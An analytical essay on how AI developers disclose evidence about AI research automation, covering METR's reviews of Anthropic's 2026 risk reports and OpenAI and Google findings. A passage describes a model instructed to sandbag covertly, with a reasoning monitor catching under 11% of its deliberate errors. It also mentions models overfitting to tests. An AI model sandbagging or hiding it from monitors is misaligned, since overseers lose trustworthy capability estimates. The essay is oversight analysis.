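
In practice, however, evidence about AI research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET. Two later economics papers help explain why.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) adds a drawback to publishing, such as helping competitors. Suppose this drawback is equivalent to losing 20 points. Developers with scores below 40 will now stay silent, and investors will assume each of them scored 20, the average for that group. A developer with a score of 40 is indifferent, because publishing earns it 40 − 20 = 20, the same as silence. Investors can no longer assume the worst, since a silent developer may have a score of 39 and methods to protect. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it redacted most of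 the evidence that METR found most informative.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that firms can withhold information even if publishing it costs nothing, as long as outsiders can't tell whether they have it. Suppose automation scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and three of 12 developers have never measured theirs. Of the other nine, the three with scores below 33⅓ stay silent and the other six publish. The three unmeasured developers would be expected to average 50, and the three hiding their scores average about 17. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they credit all six silent developers with 33⅓. A developer with a score of 10 is therefore much better off staying silent.

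This kind of hiding becomes harder once one company shows that a measurement is practical. OpenAI published its data on research agents on 6 September, and Anthropic published its index 11 days later. In November, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. These exchanges look a little like the chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, although both companies were also taking part in a debate about slowing AI down. An agreement that lets an evaluator disclose that a company redacted something also makes hiding harder, because readers then know that the evidence exists, but it doesn't make the evidence any less useful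 to rivals if the company publishes it.

### One fact for two audiences

In these models, the audience prefers a high score. Investors do, but a regulator may respond to one by imposing new duties. If a developer publishes nothing, investors may suspect that its automation is disappointing, and regulators may suspect that it is alarming. A single number will usually please only one of these groups, so the developer's best option may be to publish several measures and emphasize a different one to each.

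Anthropic's public figures from 2026 would allow this. The last row comes from the public version of its August risk report, as Brinsa recounts.

| Measure | Published value | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Automation is transforming the company |
| Staff estimate of their output, compared with no AI | About 4 times | AI is a very valuable product |
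| Work that Claude leads | 26% | Automation is substantial and growing fast |
| Work that Claude does autonomously | None | People are still in charge |
| Speedup of research | Less than 2 times | The company is below its threshold |

All five statements could be true, and Anthropic made them all in public, where investors and regulators could compare them. The table is therefore not evidence that Anthropic tailored its message. But comparing the figures requires converting productivity into progress, and that conversion is disputed.

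Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress through staff productivity would require gains roughly ten times as large as those it saw, or about 40-fold if it saw a fourfold gain. Redwood Research doubts this and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If the acceleration factor equals the productivity gain raised to some fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is roughly 2, and Redwood's implies about 0.43. A fourfold gain would then mean an acceleration factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's estimate, which is well below a threshold of two, and 1.8 on Redwood's, which is close to it.

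A developer could try to please everyone by telling customers about the fourfold productivity gain, then using the lower estimate of how much that gain speeds up progress in its risk report. If it believed that estimate, it would also tell investors that the fourfold gain had made progress only 30% faster.

### Signs of understatement and of exaggeration

Suppose a developer reports an acceleration factor of 1.4. If it has understated the result, an outside evaluator who sees all the evidence will probably arrive at a higher figure, and the omitted material will contain more successes than failures. The developer's private plans may also reveal the understatement. If its board has approved a budget that assumes AI will cut the time to the next model from 12 months to six, managers are counting on a factor of about two.

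Exaggeration should leave the opposite traces to underreporting. The evaluator's figure will be lower than the published one, and the developer will have left out failed tasks, tasks that humans had to rescue, and work that engineers later threw away. The developer will still budget the usual 12 months for the next model, whatever its executives have told investors. Later models will arrive no faster than before, though outsiders would need to see several releases to be sure.

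A developer that tailors its message will overstate automation in figures that trigger no obligations, such as those about code output or an AI "intern", and understate it in figures that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator who checked only the marketing claims would conclude that the company exaggerates. The evaluator would have to check the threshold findings separately, because a company that oversells its coding agents could still be understating its acceleration factor.

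## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's checks

Twice in 2026, METR compared what Anthropic had published about AI research automation with private evidence behind it. The first check covered Anthropic's February summary of a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. The second covered an August statement about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Both times, METR criticized the wording but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Outsiders know most of what they do about either case because Anthropic let METR see private evidence.

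### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its rewritten policy, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", reasoning that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in AI or other key fields. Anthropic's own tests gave only limited support for that claim about the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of one internal suite of machine-learning tasks. It scored 0.613 on a second suite, which included scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so the suite could no longer rule out that equivalence.

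That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." They said the main gaps were that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organization to set priorities. Still, they estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

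Anthropic's "none" refers to the answers after it had followed up with some of the respondents. Five of the 16 first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card but left it out of the risk report's account of the survey.

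METR began its official review on 6 March, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never answered the question directly. The company said this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the reply as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* proposed a more accurate summary: one participant did not directly answer, and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

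METR published its criticisms in May and rated the severity of each. It rated none as "critical", its term for a problem serious enough that METR would reject the report's conclusion.

| Feature of the survey or summary | METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "under 50%" | The true level of risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | The published result was inaccurate | Significant |
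| Staff judged what the model could do with better tools | People answer such questions poorly, especially about models they have barely used | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk | Staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey | Minor |
| The title and labels revealed the purpose | Staff may have leaned towards a low answer | Minor |
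| Only 16 people responded | The sample was weak evidence | Minor |
| The question specified "modest" scaffolding, but the report omitted the word | The report slightly overstated the result | Minor |

The first objection weakens Anthropic's argument the most, because fifteen answers of "under 50%" cannot support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option for "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

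The survey's framing also favored low estimates of the model's abilities. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the next tier in its system of safety levels. In the table with the crucial question, it asked about abilities that a human in the job would have but "that we don't expect to see" in the model. METR did not consider it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the ASL-4 label might anchor people towards understating what the model could do.

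Contacting only the five may have been less of a problem than it appears. Suppose 20 of 100 people surveyed believe that a model could replace a colleague, and one in ten believers and one in ten non-believers misread the question and answer wrongly. The survey records 26 yeses, 18 from believers and 8 from people who meant no. If the company rechecks only the yeses and those 8 people correct their answers, the total falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20 than 26 was. Rechecking only the yeses can therefore make a result more accurate when real yeses are rare, as long as nobody feels pressured to change their answer. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them.

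METR also thought Anthropic was asking too narrow a question. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people still chose the direction of research, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's only evidence about such a speedup was the trend in its models' performance, which it described, with low confidence, as "relatively steady" over the past year.

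METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards lower risk. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had needed to rely solely on the evidence in the original risk report.

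The sentence about the survey narrowly meets the first of the three conditions for strategic underreporting, because Anthropic reported sixteen "no" answers when it had fifteen and one missing answer. Its broader finding of very low risk did not understate the risk shown by the evidence as a whole, since METR reached the same finding with more information.

On the second condition, Anthropic explained to METR that the fifth person had not answered directly, so somebody at Anthropic knew this. That employee may sincerely have read the reply as a no. Someone who says yes to an easier question has not said yes to the harder one, and a slightly careless employee could record that as a no. Nothing published shows whether the people who approved the report knew about the problem.

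The timing counts against the third condition, that the developer gains if readers believe the lower result. When Anthropic published the system card, its old policy still attached a duty to the entry-level research threshold, yet the card disclosed that five people had first answered differently. The risk report left them out, but Anthropic published it after dropping that threshold. If Anthropic had wanted to avoid the duty by hiding the five, it would have left them out of the system card. It would also have had little reason to publish a score of 0.613 beside its own limit of 0.6.

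More likely, the people who ran the survey expected the model to fall short, wrote the questions with that in mind and rechecked the answers that surprised them. This could have biased the survey without anyone believing that the published result was wrong. Several of the flaws METR found would push the result down. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

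### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next report covered stronger models and was less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research in its contents and covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software.

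In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is also the factor at which its threshold for dramatic acceleration applies. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

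On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. METR therefore criticized Anthropic for sounding too sure, but did not conclude that its answer was wrong.

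The public sentence fairly reported Anthropic's best guess. If the company distrusted its central estimate because it was probably too high, "not yet" was the right answer to a yes-or-no question. But the sentence left out the chance of being wrong, and few readers would guess from "not yet" how large that chance could be. Even if Anthropic's staff privately lowered the estimate to 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would see about a one-in-four chance that the true factor was above two.

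Readers of the public report got other warnings. Benzinga reported that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks and early signs of acceleration. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had downgraded its own February verdict. Readers of this coverage would have known that Anthropic saw some change, but they could not have learned how close the company thought it was to a twofold acceleration.

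Mowshowitz saw a similar problem in the public text, arguing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times essentially conceded an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged. Mowshowitz also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. METR did see the private version, but as part of a separate project.

### Estimating the acceleration

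That project ran from 12 August, about when the report came out, to 29 October. METR's staff did about as much work as two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

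Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the abilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were probably growing at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

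The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. In the example, if Anthropic's normal pace was 12 points a year but its models improved by only 10 a year in the baseline period, the real acceleration would be 19 divided by 12, or about 1.6. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

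The case for acceleration also depended partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models made a lasting change look more likely. An outsider using the same benchmarks and method without access to those models would have had a much weaker case.

The later data suggest that Anthropic's February description of progress as "relatively steady" was probably out of date when Anthropic published it, though its stated low confidence was appropriate. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025, the four months to February would have brought about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate. The extra three and a half months could easily go unnoticed with only a handful of model releases to judge from.

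METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now tried far more. METR judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

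This attribution matters when judging the August sentence, because Anthropic compared its pace of research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the past pace. Using METR's figures of 1.9 and 80%, the pace rose by 0.9 of the old rate, with AI contributing 0.72 and everything else 0.18. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the old rate, so AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). On these figures, "not yet by a factor of 2" would still have been true in October.

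But METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, so the answer could be above or below two. The calculation also assumes that the contributions add up, which is unlikely to be exactly right when new staff use AI too.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approached the question through researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. If training computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup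 in algorithms, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that researchers must now work about ten times as fast to sustain the doubled pace.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. The acceleration implied by a 12-fold gain depends on how productivity converts into progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take a gain of about 40-fold, while Redwood Research had guessed five-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain gives an acceleration factor of 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate, 2.1 on Cotra's and 2.9 on Redwood's. A developer, honest or not,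 could therefore land below the threshold by using its own conversion.

### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's two November publications, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative for their conclusions about risk. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

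The public can therefore check the calculation of 1.9 more easily than the overall judgment of "about twice". The most serious omission may be the information about bottlenecks. The acceleration may fade if experiments soon have to wait for chips however fast the researchers work, or it may compound if no bottleneck arises. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing.

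Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post on X that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but repeated the company's argument that the redacted details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

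This explanation fits the missing items, because estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks would help a rival decide where to invest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an earlier METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had fewer commercial secrets to reveal. The contrast therefore fits Anthropic's account but doesn't prove it.

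The redactions could still have made the acceleration look less convincing. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. To make the result look low, Anthropic would first have had to redact METR's headline figure of about twice the old rate. Anthropic left that figure in, along with the 1.97 from its own private report.

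Anthropic also ended one of METR's checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to verify how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check would have tested a figure that Anthropic publishes about itself, though it would not have produced an acceleration factor.

### From the prospectus to the determination

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It had filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by 27 October, when *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked to it. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic had stated in the prospectus "earlier this week" that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The first filing was more than a week old by then, so the statement may come from an amended version. On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the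 threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Progress "relatively steady" over the past year, with low confidence | Public |
| August | Research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | Public |
| August | Central estimate just below two; "plausible" that the factor exceeds two | Anthropic, later METR |
| Late September | Speedup of at least 1.5 (Opus 5.5 system card) | Public |
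| Autumn | Speedup of about 1.7 (a Claude Haiku system card) | Public |
| Early November | "May imminently meet" the threshold (prospectus) | Public |
| 5 November | About twice the old rate; 1.9 on the main index (METR) | Public |
| 10 November | Threshold met | Public |

The two system-card estimates Mowshowitz cites are both lower than the figure METR found in the private August report. This looks odd if AI was speeding up research more each month, but the figures may not measure the same thing. The August figure of 1.97 came from a single leading indicator, while the system-card estimate of 1.7 came from the capability trend without the newest internal models. Adding those models raised it to about 1.9. The other estimate, "at least 1.5", is a lower limit, so it is consistent with a true factor of two. Still, a reader who saw only the public figures would have thought in October that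 Anthropic was further from its threshold than its own staff had thought in August.

Cotra believed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when it used the word "imminently". METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and had attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which Cotra thought satisfied both parts of the definition. Anthropic could reply that METR's estimate was uncertain, that benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks, and that a formal determination takes time. It may also have had good reason to keep the prospectus cautious, because a company can be liable for misleading investors, but it made the determination within days.

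The determination does not establish when Anthropic crossed the threshold. If the models of 15 July had already crossed it, Anthropic declared this 118 days late, and at double the old pace those four months would have brought nearly eight months' worth of progress. If most of METR's researchers were right, the delay was shorter or there was none. Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, so a new forecast could have met the threshold without any sudden change in the measurements. Readers of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, also from November, also need the determination, because the card describes one model and the threshold concerns the whole company's rate of progress.

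### Whether the August wording was strategic

The August case meets the first condition more clearly than the survey does. Anthropic's evidence indicated a factor close to two and possibly higher, and the public sentence did not indicate how close. The sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate, but the company could easily have foreseen that readers would assume a lower figure. METR's preferred wording, "roughly two", was just as short.

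The evidence of knowledge is also stronger here than in the survey case, where the problem lay in one person's reply that senior managers may never have seen. The caveat about exceeding two was in the private version of the same report, so anyone who approved both versions had it in front of them. McCandlish's remark in November that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research is also closer to the private wording than to the public one. But he had another three months of data by then, and someone could know about the caveat without expecting its absence to mislead people.

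No published draft, message or testimony shows why Anthropic worded the sentence as it did. Avoiding the duties attached to the threshold is a possible motive, but Anthropic had already taken on some of them voluntarily. The share sale gave it a reason to prefer a high figure. Secrecy explains the redacted data better than it explains this sentence, since "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" discloses no research method. Rivals would have learned from it that heavy automation was producing gains, and a company that wanted them to believe otherwise would meet the definition of strategic underreporting.

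Anthropic's later conduct makes deliberate deception less likely. METR's staff started work at Anthropic around the time the report came out, so the people who approved the public wording had reason to expect that outsiders would compare it with the private evidence. Anthropic then gave METR the private version and let METR publish the discrepancy, although Anthropic could have redacted the figure of 1.97. Less than three months after writing "not yet", Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

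Caution about an uncertain number, or a habit of answering the policy's question yes or no, would explain the August sentence at least as well as a plan to mislead would. Anthropic's records from preparing the public version could show which explanation is right, because they would show who chose to leave out the caveat and what reason they gave.

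## The reporting records of OpenAI, Google and other developers

METR could judge Anthropic's wording because it had seen the private evidence behind it. For other developers, outsiders mostly have to compare public documents with each other. OpenAI has published the most to compare. Between July and November 2026, it issued five findings on AI self-improvement, its name for the risk category that covers AI research automation.

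| Date in 2026 | Models | Self-improvement tests reported | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Five new tests, plus METR's evaluation of Sol | All below High |
| 6 August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | None | Both below High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The same five | Below High |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Two of the five | Both below High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Tests for the High level | Astra High, Sol below |

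### OpenAI's tests and its grounds

Three of the five tests introduced in July are OpenAI's versions of public exercises: training a small language model faster, improving an existing model through further training, and machine-learning competitions. The other two come from the company's own work. In the debugging test, a model must find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days. In KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip, for OpenAI's own hardware.

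New tests can hide a trend if nobody runs the older models on them. OpenAI ran older models on its new tests and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were meaningfully better at debugging than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It showed most of the scores only as charts.

The reasons OpenAI gave for its July finding were mainly weaknesses it had noticed in the models. They solved only some of the difficult bugs. When they had to improve another model, they often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and with more reasoning effort they sometimes tuned their work too closely to the test. OpenAI also said that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model can design and run a frontier-scale one.

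These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-5.6 could run a research programme, but weaker reasons for placing it below High. That level describes a very capable mid-career engineer working as an assistant, and many such engineers have never designed a frontier-scale training run. METR's evaluation is limited as evidence for this finding in the same way, because METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, which is a much higher bar than High.

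OpenAI's 6 August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covered new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI tested their biological and hacking abilities again but skipped the self-improvement tests. It explained that the new Sol performed much like the July version on several measures of intelligence, and that it had considered the July version below High. Skipping the tests is sensible if July's models were far below High, but OpenAI had not stated how far below they were. OpenAI also gave this explanation only for Sol, although its finding covers Luna too. This matters less because Luna is the smaller model.

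### Thirty-two bugs out of 41

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test. The card describes this score as below OpenAI's "indicative threshold for High capability" but does not give the threshold's value.

If each bug counts equally, 78.05% is 32 bugs out of 41. One more would have brought the score to 80.5%, so Astra missed the threshold by at least one bug and at most nine. The test is also too small to show whether Astra's true success rate is above or below a threshold close to its score. If the 41 bugs are a fair sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 63% to 88%, which would include a threshold of 80% or 85%.

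In the same card, OpenAI explained its biology findings much better than its self-improvement findings. It stated a threshold for each of the four biology tests of High capability and explained where the number came from. In one virology test, the threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. For self-improvement, the text mentions a threshold only for the debugging test. OpenAI wrote that Astra "performs strongly" on kernels but did not explain how strong a result would count towards High. It also gave no rule for combining the five self-improvement results.

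OpenAI also took more care to avoid underestimating its model in biology than in self-improvement. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as successes. On one set of laboratory questions, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, past a threshold of 80%. The equivalent for self-improvement would be to count cheating runs as successes, but OpenAI's version of PostTrainBench gives them zero.

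OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations give "a lower bound on potential capabilities", so a finding of "below High" also needs an argument about how much the testers might have missed. The card's self-improvement section has no such argument and no outside evaluation. By contrast, the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking.

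Another OpenAI experiment makes low scores from Astra harder to trust. Testers told the model to sandbag and to hide this from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could both lower their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on Monorepo-Bench, a software test that OpenAI used until July to assess self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

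Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and it scored higher than Sol on debugging, so there is no particular sign that it held back on the research tests. METR's check on GPT-5 relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, but this experiment suggests that if a developer told a model like Astra to do badly, its reasoning might now show little trace of the instruction.

OpenAI corrected other parts of the card after publication, but the change log lists no correction to the self-improvement section. OpenAI clarified its alignment tests on 9 September and revised Astra's scores on a health test on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. In an appendix added on 22 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra's debugging result was below the Critical threshold, but in the main text it wrote that the result was below High. Both statements can be true, since anything below High is also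 below Critical. But someone who read only the appendix might suppose that Astra had already reached High, so if this was a slip, it made the model look stronger.

### An intern but not an assistant

OpenAI announced its automated research intern three days after publishing the finding that Astra was below High. Both statements can be true because the two terms are defined differently. High concerns the effect of giving every researcher a very capable assistant at the level of a mid-career engineer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Sam Altman's original aim, from October 2025, as "an intern-level AI research assistant". An intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI's intern has to complete only well-defined tasks under human direction, with no minimum success rate.

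These statements are harder to reconcile when the evidence for the intern is applied to the High level. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent-workday were worth 32% of a good engineer's day, the agents would do as much work as one full-time assistant per person (3.1 × 0.32 is about 1). Running time alone can't show whether an agent-workday is worth that much, but the figure isn't absurd.

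The best reply is that the High level concerns *every* researcher, and usage was very uneven. Measured in dollars, staff at the 90th percentile used about 12 times as much as the median, so an average of one assistant per person could mean several for heavy users and a fraction of one for most people. OpenAI also counts infrastructure builders and project managers as "researchers", and some of them may have little use for a coding agent.

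OpenAI's statements about debugging are in similar tension. It reported in the announcement that colleagues found agents excellent at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, but in the system card it described research debugging as "not fully solved". Again, both can be true, because the 41 test bugs were chosen from ones that took skilled people hours or days. An agent that fixes all the ordinary faults could leave few requests in a help channel and still fail on those bugs.

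The card's threshold finding is also about one model, while the usage data in the announcement covers every model OpenAI's researchers were running. OpenAI had restricted Astra's internal use for a period, so older models probably did much of the work recorded by mid-August, which makes the data poor evidence about Astra. But if older models were already giving researchers close to an assistant's help, a stronger model would presumably give more once staff could use it freely.

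OpenAI could have discussed this in the card. Its usage figures were already more than two weeks old, and they concern the effect on researchers, which the High level describes. Instead, it based the finding on its five tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the seven-point summary of Astra's safety that it published on launch day, does not mention self-improvement. OpenAI therefore reported the modest finding in the middle of a long technical document but announced the impressive claim separately.

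OpenAI had little motive to report a low finding, although the contrast is consistent with a company telling customers one thing and regulators another. The High level requires stronger security, but OpenAI had already introduced encrypted model files, stricter isolation and universal monitoring because of Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, so a High finding would have added little burden. OpenAI also published its agents' workload the same week, which a company worried about public alarm would have been unlikely to do.

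Seventy-five days after the earlier Astra card, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its High tier for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that tier. The two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and differ only in self-improvement. The contents list in Mowshowitz's commentary on the new card includes a section on how self-improvement could lead to harm. The corresponding analysis in the earlier Astra card covered only biological, chemical and cyber threats.

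This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was determined never to report High. Astra may have been close to the level in September and its successor somewhat better, or Astra may have already crossed it. The sequence fits both explanations, and both remain possible because OpenAI did not state the threshold and the test was small. OpenAI could make it clearer which is true by publishing the threshold and the successor's score on the same 41 bugs.

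### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's model cards from the winter of 2025–26 rely on METR's RE-Bench tasks for their findings about research automation. In the February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported an average score of 1.27, on a scale where a strong human reference solution scores 1. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04 three months earlier. On a task to speed up a fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the reference solution took 94. That result scores about 1.6 on RE-Bench's logarithmic scale.

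Google nevertheless found that the model's average score of 1.27 was below its alert threshold. A model can therefore beat the human reference solutions on average without triggering the closer assessment that an alert requires. A threshold that high may be justified, because a model can excel at short, clearly scored tasks and still be unable to replace a research team. But readers need to know what score would trigger an alert if one well above the human reference does not.

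Averaging also makes the best result less noticeable. A laboratory benefits from an agent that excels at one kind of engineering, even if it is mediocre at others, because staff can assign it that work. However, Google included the 47-second result in the card, which a company trying to hide the model's strengths would have left out.

Like OpenAI, Google has advertised research automation separately from its safety findings. In May 2025 it announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23% and shortened that training by 1%. This announcement is easy to reconcile with the safety findings, because a 1% saving on a training run is worth a lot of money to Google but is nowhere near a substantial acceleration of AI progress. The safety findings would be more persuasive if Google included the total of such savings,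 since its framework relies on the company knowing how fast it is moving.

### Developers without a threshold

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) sets thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for AI research automation. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) covers malicious use and loss of control, and also has no threshold for AI research automation. In its Grok 4 model card that month, xAI reported tests of dangerous knowledge and of behaviour such as deception, but no measurement of how much AI research the model could do.

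The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, published detailed technical reports in 2025 with scores in coding and mathematics. Those scores are relevant to research automation, but the companies drew no conclusions about it from them. The fullest Chinese work on the subject came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. The laboratory included uncontrolled AI research among seven risks in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models from several companies, and found that none had crossed even its lower warning line for that risk.

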